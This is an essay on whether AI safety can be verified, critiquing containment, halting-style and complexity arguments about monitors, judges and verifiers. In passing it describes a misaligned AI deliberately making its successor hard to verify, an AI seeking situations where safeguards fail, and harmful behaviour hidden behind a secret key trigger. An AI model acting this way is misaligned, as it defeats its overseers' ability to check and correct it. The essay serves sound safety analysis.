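Several authors argue that nobody could prove a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, to be safe. Some rely on the halting problem, which is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory. Others accept that real computers are finite and rely on complexity theorems, or on an undecidable problem about finite structures. Most of the theorems they cite are correct, so whether the arguments succeed depends mainly on their assumptions about the AI.

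### A reduction from halting to harm

The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, a controller must block R whenever running it on D would harm humans, and allow it otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always correctly decides whether running R on D would harm humans.

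No procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will cause harm. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step exactly when T halts on I. A procedure that decided whether programs cause harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proves that no procedure works for every program. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

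The argument works only if the superintelligence might run any program and then do harm depending on the outcome. Turing's theorem does not support that assumption, which concerns how engineers build the system. A system may be able to run any program without being free to act on the result. For example, if a verified kernel runs a Python interpreter without giving it network access, the interpreter can run any program that fits in memory but can never send an email.

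The definition of containment is also very demanding. A controller that blocks every program prevents all harm, but it does not count because it also blocks harmless programs. The theorem rules out only a controller that is both sound and complete, so a sound controller could still work by approving only programs that come with a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice we would have to accept some errors, however rare, but those errors could all be harmless programs that the controller blocks.

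### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk soon replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to verify particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

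One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, the busy beaver, supports this reply. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any halting machine with the same number of control states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021 the five-state case was still open because there were about 40 machines that nobody had proved to run for ever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a machine-checked proof that the record holder from 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, cannot be beaten. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability does not rule out settling the question for a given number of states.

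CSER's reply does not show that every particular program can be verified. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a verifier uses such a system to check a program that searches all the system's proofs for a contradiction and does harm only if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program is harmless, but the verifier cannot prove that it is harmless. Such programs are contrived, however, and CSER notes that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

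CSER also argues that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on. This part of the reply is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run new code, although restricted permissions and time limits can still constrain what that code does. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and considers this potentially a great source of risk.

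*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Universality makes some questions about a system undecidable, but not all. For example, Rule 110 is universal, but the pattern 01010 provably never appears after its first row.

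### The finiteness objection

Another objection, a valid one, is that Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem applies to no real machine. Their superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which needs unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so its safety is decidable.

Marvin Minsky's 1967 warning about arguments that rely only on finiteness applies here. He pointed out that a machine with a million two-state parts could take so long to repeat a state that the evolution of galaxies would be brief in comparison, even if the machine ran at the frequency of cosmic rays. Such a machine stores only a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph.

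Minsky's calculation covers only one method, following the machine until it repeats a state. Complexity theory provides a stronger reply because Alfonseca and colleagues' construction also works for finite machines. Suppose the new program gives T only m bits of memory and does harm if T halts. Deciding whether such programs do harm is PSPACE-complete. If the program instead lets T run for up to k steps, with k written in binary and enough memory for all k steps, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case. The finiteness objection therefore refutes the claim that a general verifier is impossible, but not the claim that it would be too slow in the worst case.

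### Machines guaranteed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI systems only from components that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. They assume that people have already written a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input.

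Melo and colleagues reject the finiteness objection, arguing that verifying any computer would require a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to verify it. But the main obstacle is time, since detecting a repeated state takes little extra memory.

Melo and colleagues mainly propose that every AI system should be guaranteed to halt. A language model may never produce the token that ends its answer, so the surrounding software stops it after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. They claim that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true if the system has finitely many possible inputs, because one can run it on each one and apply the judge.

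Knowing that a program always halts does not make it decidable whether the program can give a forbidden output, if its inputs can be arbitrarily long. Consider a program that receives a number k, runs T for k steps, and gives a forbidden output only if T has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether any input makes it give a forbidden output requires deciding whether T halts. To guarantee decidability, the inputs must therefore be limited as well as the running time. Real computers are finite, so the problem is already decidable for them, and a time limit matters because of its effect on complexity. As with the agents discussed earlier, a short limit puts the problem of finding a violation in NP, whereas the problem is PSPACE-complete for an agent that has fixed storage and may run indefinitely.

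Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable problem may still be intractable, and suggest a limit of about 2^80 states instead of 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 states at a billion per second would take about 38 million years on one computer, or 38 years on a million computers. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more than 2^80 prompts of five tokens, so the limit rules out exhaustive checks of any useful language model.

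A more practical suggestion is to have the judge check each output while the system is running, instead of verifying the network. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard answer that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts everything the system outputs, whatever the network does. This guarantee is valid but only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining a judge is the main difficulty. A judge that considers one output at a time may also approve a series of actions that are harmful in combination.

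Another proposal is to give the AI a utility function in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. Halting is guaranteed only if the AI actually maximises that function, which would itself need proof. A step counter outside the model does not depend on the model's objective.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any single finite system, but notes that checking it can be PSPACE-hard. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a guarantee must cover every finite system that the AI might turn itself into, and that this makes the problem undecidable by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

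Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of *first-order logic*, whether it is true in all finite structures. Sentences in this logic use words such as "and", "not", "for every" and "there is" to describe objects and their relations. A *structure* is a collection of objects with specified relations, such as the people in a queue and the relation "is ahead of". The sentence "if the objects form a queue, one of them is last" is true in every finite structure but false for the whole numbers, which have no last member.

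The usual proof turns a Turing machine into a sentence. The objects represent both moments and squares of the tape. The relations record what each square holds at each moment, where the head is and which control state the machine is in. The sentence states that the machine starts correctly, follows its table at every step and eventually halts.

If the machine halts after 50 steps, a structure with 51 objects can hold the complete record, so the sentence is true in at least one finite structure. If the machine keeps writing a 1 and moving right forever, no finite structure can contain a record that ends with the machine halting, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that could always decide whether a sentence is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

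*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof that starts from a string-matching puzzle instead of the halting problem. It also shows that a single relation between pairs of objects is enough to make the problem undecidable. The theorem implies that no set of proof rules can establish every sentence true in all finite structures. If such rules existed, one could decide whether a machine halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. But complete proof rules do exist for sentences true in all structures, finite and infinite.

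Each structure in Trakhtenbrot's theorem is finite, but there is no limit on their size. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that a safety guarantee must cover systems of every size, which the theorem does not support. An AI with m bits of storage has at most 2^m states. Its program is stored in the same memory as its data, so when it rewrites its code, it moves from one of these states to another. A search of all the states it can reach would cover every version it could become.

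The premise is more plausible for an AI that can acquire new hardware, because a verifier would need some limit on how much the AI could obtain. But even a guarantee that covers systems of every size can be easy to prove. For example, the two-line proof about the counter that adds 2 works for a counter with 64 bits or 64 million bits.

The claim about PSPACE is correct for the worst case, but Gumbau Mezquita overstates its consequences. The paper warns of an impossible explosion of memory, but problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, though they may take exponential time. The paper also claims that if P differs from PSPACE, some cases have no method faster than exponential, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

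### Self-modification and supervision

Gumbau Mezquita makes a separate argument about self-modifying AI with unlimited memory, using *Rice's theorem*. This theorem extends the halting result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita uses it to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's safety will survive its next self-modification, and then infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

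A simple example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 7, and suppose each self-modification adds 2 to all its answers. A program that always answers 5 is safe, but its next version is not. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will affect its safety. But a program that begins by always answering 0 will then answer 2, then 4, then 6. We can prove that it will always be safe, even though its behaviour never stops changing.

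Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AIs cannot help, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so would need its own supervisor. But a small proof checker can check a proof written by a far more capable system. The paper also proves that if a verifier checks a system's outputs on only finitely many inputs, some unsafe system will behave well on exactly those inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not apply to a verifier that analyses the system's code or weights.

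### From all systems to one system

All these arguments need a step from "no verifier works for every system" to "nobody can verify this system".

| Question | What the theorems show |
|---|---|
| Is a program safe? (any program, unlimited memory) | Undecidable |
| Is a sentence true in all finite structures? (any sentence) | Undecidable |
| Is a system safe? (any short description of a finite system) | PSPACE-complete |
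| Is this particular finite system safe? | The answer is computable, but the theorems do not show how hard it is to find |

Gumbau Mezquita makes the same unsupported inference about chess. Ordinary chess has about 10^44 positions, and nobody has worked out perfect play. The paper connects this with the PSPACE-completeness of chess generalized to boards of any size, but that theorem implies nothing about the 8 × 8 board. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that it is an empirical question whether a particular AI ever becomes unsafe without its verifier noticing.

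The best argument for optimism is that we need only some useful systems that we can verify, and none of the theorems rules out such systems. Developers could design an AI with verification in mind, as the seL4 team did with its kernel, and use a sound verifier that rejects anything it cannot prove safe.

The strongest argument for pessimism is that developers choose systems for their capabilities, and the verifier may reject all of the most capable ones. A misaligned AI that helped to design its successor could also deliberately make the successor hard to verify. The theorems partly support this argument. They show that if P differs from PSPACE, any fast, sound verifier must fail to verify some safe systems, but not that these include the systems developers want.

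### Yao's appeal to the worst case

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", one of which comes from complexity theory. Yao turns a logical formula with m variables into an AI that takes an m-bit input and acts safely exactly when that input makes the formula true. The AI is safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment, so checking its safety is coNP-complete. This proof is correct and resembles the one for ReLU networks.

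Yao then applies the result to AI that may fail at most once in a billion decisions. At a thousand decisions per second, even that rate would mean a failure every 11.6 days. But the proof covers only permitted failure rates below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits, because a formula may be false under just one of its 2^m assignments. One in a billion is below that limit only if the input has at most 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of that length. Deciding whether a failure rate exceeds one in a billion may still be hard for longer inputs, but proving it would need a different argument.

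Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals would seek out unusual situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want proofs that cover every input. But the hardness theorem is about the worst case among systems, and an AI that searches for unusual situations is not necessarily hard to verify.

Some of the other pillars contain errors. Yao claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have zero volume, so training will almost never find one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always make a safe network unsafe, which is false for a network with a margin of safety. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the network x − 10 never gives a positive output, and neither does any network whose weight and bias each differ from these by less than 1. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies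 met the safety threshold, whereas a set with zero volume would almost certainly have contained none of them.

In another proof, Yao hides harmful behaviour behind a secret cryptographic key and concludes that detecting it would require breaking the encryption. But about half of all inputs trigger the behaviour, so a few random tests would probably reveal it. A much rarer trigger would avoid this problem.

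Yao's central argument does not depend on complexity theory. Yao argues that we use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules for a task, and that making the result safe would require examples that cover those same rules. This is a serious difficulty for broad aims such as "avoid harm", but some safety rules are easy to state even when the rules for the task are not. For example, we can specify a maximum speed for a car without writing down everything a good driver knows.

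Yao concludes that developers must limit AI's capabilities, accept risks they cannot rule out, or find ways to make systems safe by construction. The last option is close to what Melo and colleagues propose.

### Großmann's case against relying on alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) uses complexity theory more cautiously. Großmann cites the hardness results for temporal logic, ReLU networks and transformers, along with the work of Yao and of Alfonseca and colleagues. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but considers worst-case analysis appropriate for "general guarantees".

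That phrase could mean a guarantee that one system is safe in all situations, or a procedure for certifying every system. The theorems limit only the procedure. They support Großmann's doubts about a general method for certifying alignment, but not the title's stronger claim that alignment is unsolvable.

Großmann also cites a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some specially constructed language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues also found settings in which filtering outputs is intractable. In such settings, the judge that Melo and colleagues need could not be both fast and accurate.

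Much of Großmann's case relies on other arguments. One argument is that alignment has no fixed target. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, as its users wished. If transformers later caused severe harm, people who judged the AI by its consequences would call it misaligned in retrospect. AI may also change the values by which people judge it. Großmann adds that even very rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times.

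Großmann finally argues that systems that are safe individually may not be safe together. Two purchasing agents might each obey a limit of $100 but together overspend a shared budget of $150. Effects on society can be harder to foresee. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing in which sending more police to an area led to more recorded crime there, which led the system to send still more police. This could happen even if the records were accurate wherever the police patrolled.

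*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal, would combine a verifier with a formal specification and a mathematical model of the world. Großmann objects that its guarantees would hold only if the specification and the model were correct, and that having an accurate model of an open and changing world is a strong assumption.

These objections would remain even if verification were instantaneous, so they are a stronger reason than computational complexity to doubt that a proof about a model could show that its use is safe for society. Such proofs can still be useful. For example, a verifier could check that the two purchasing agents never exceed their shared budget, but only if somebody had thought to include that budget in the specification.
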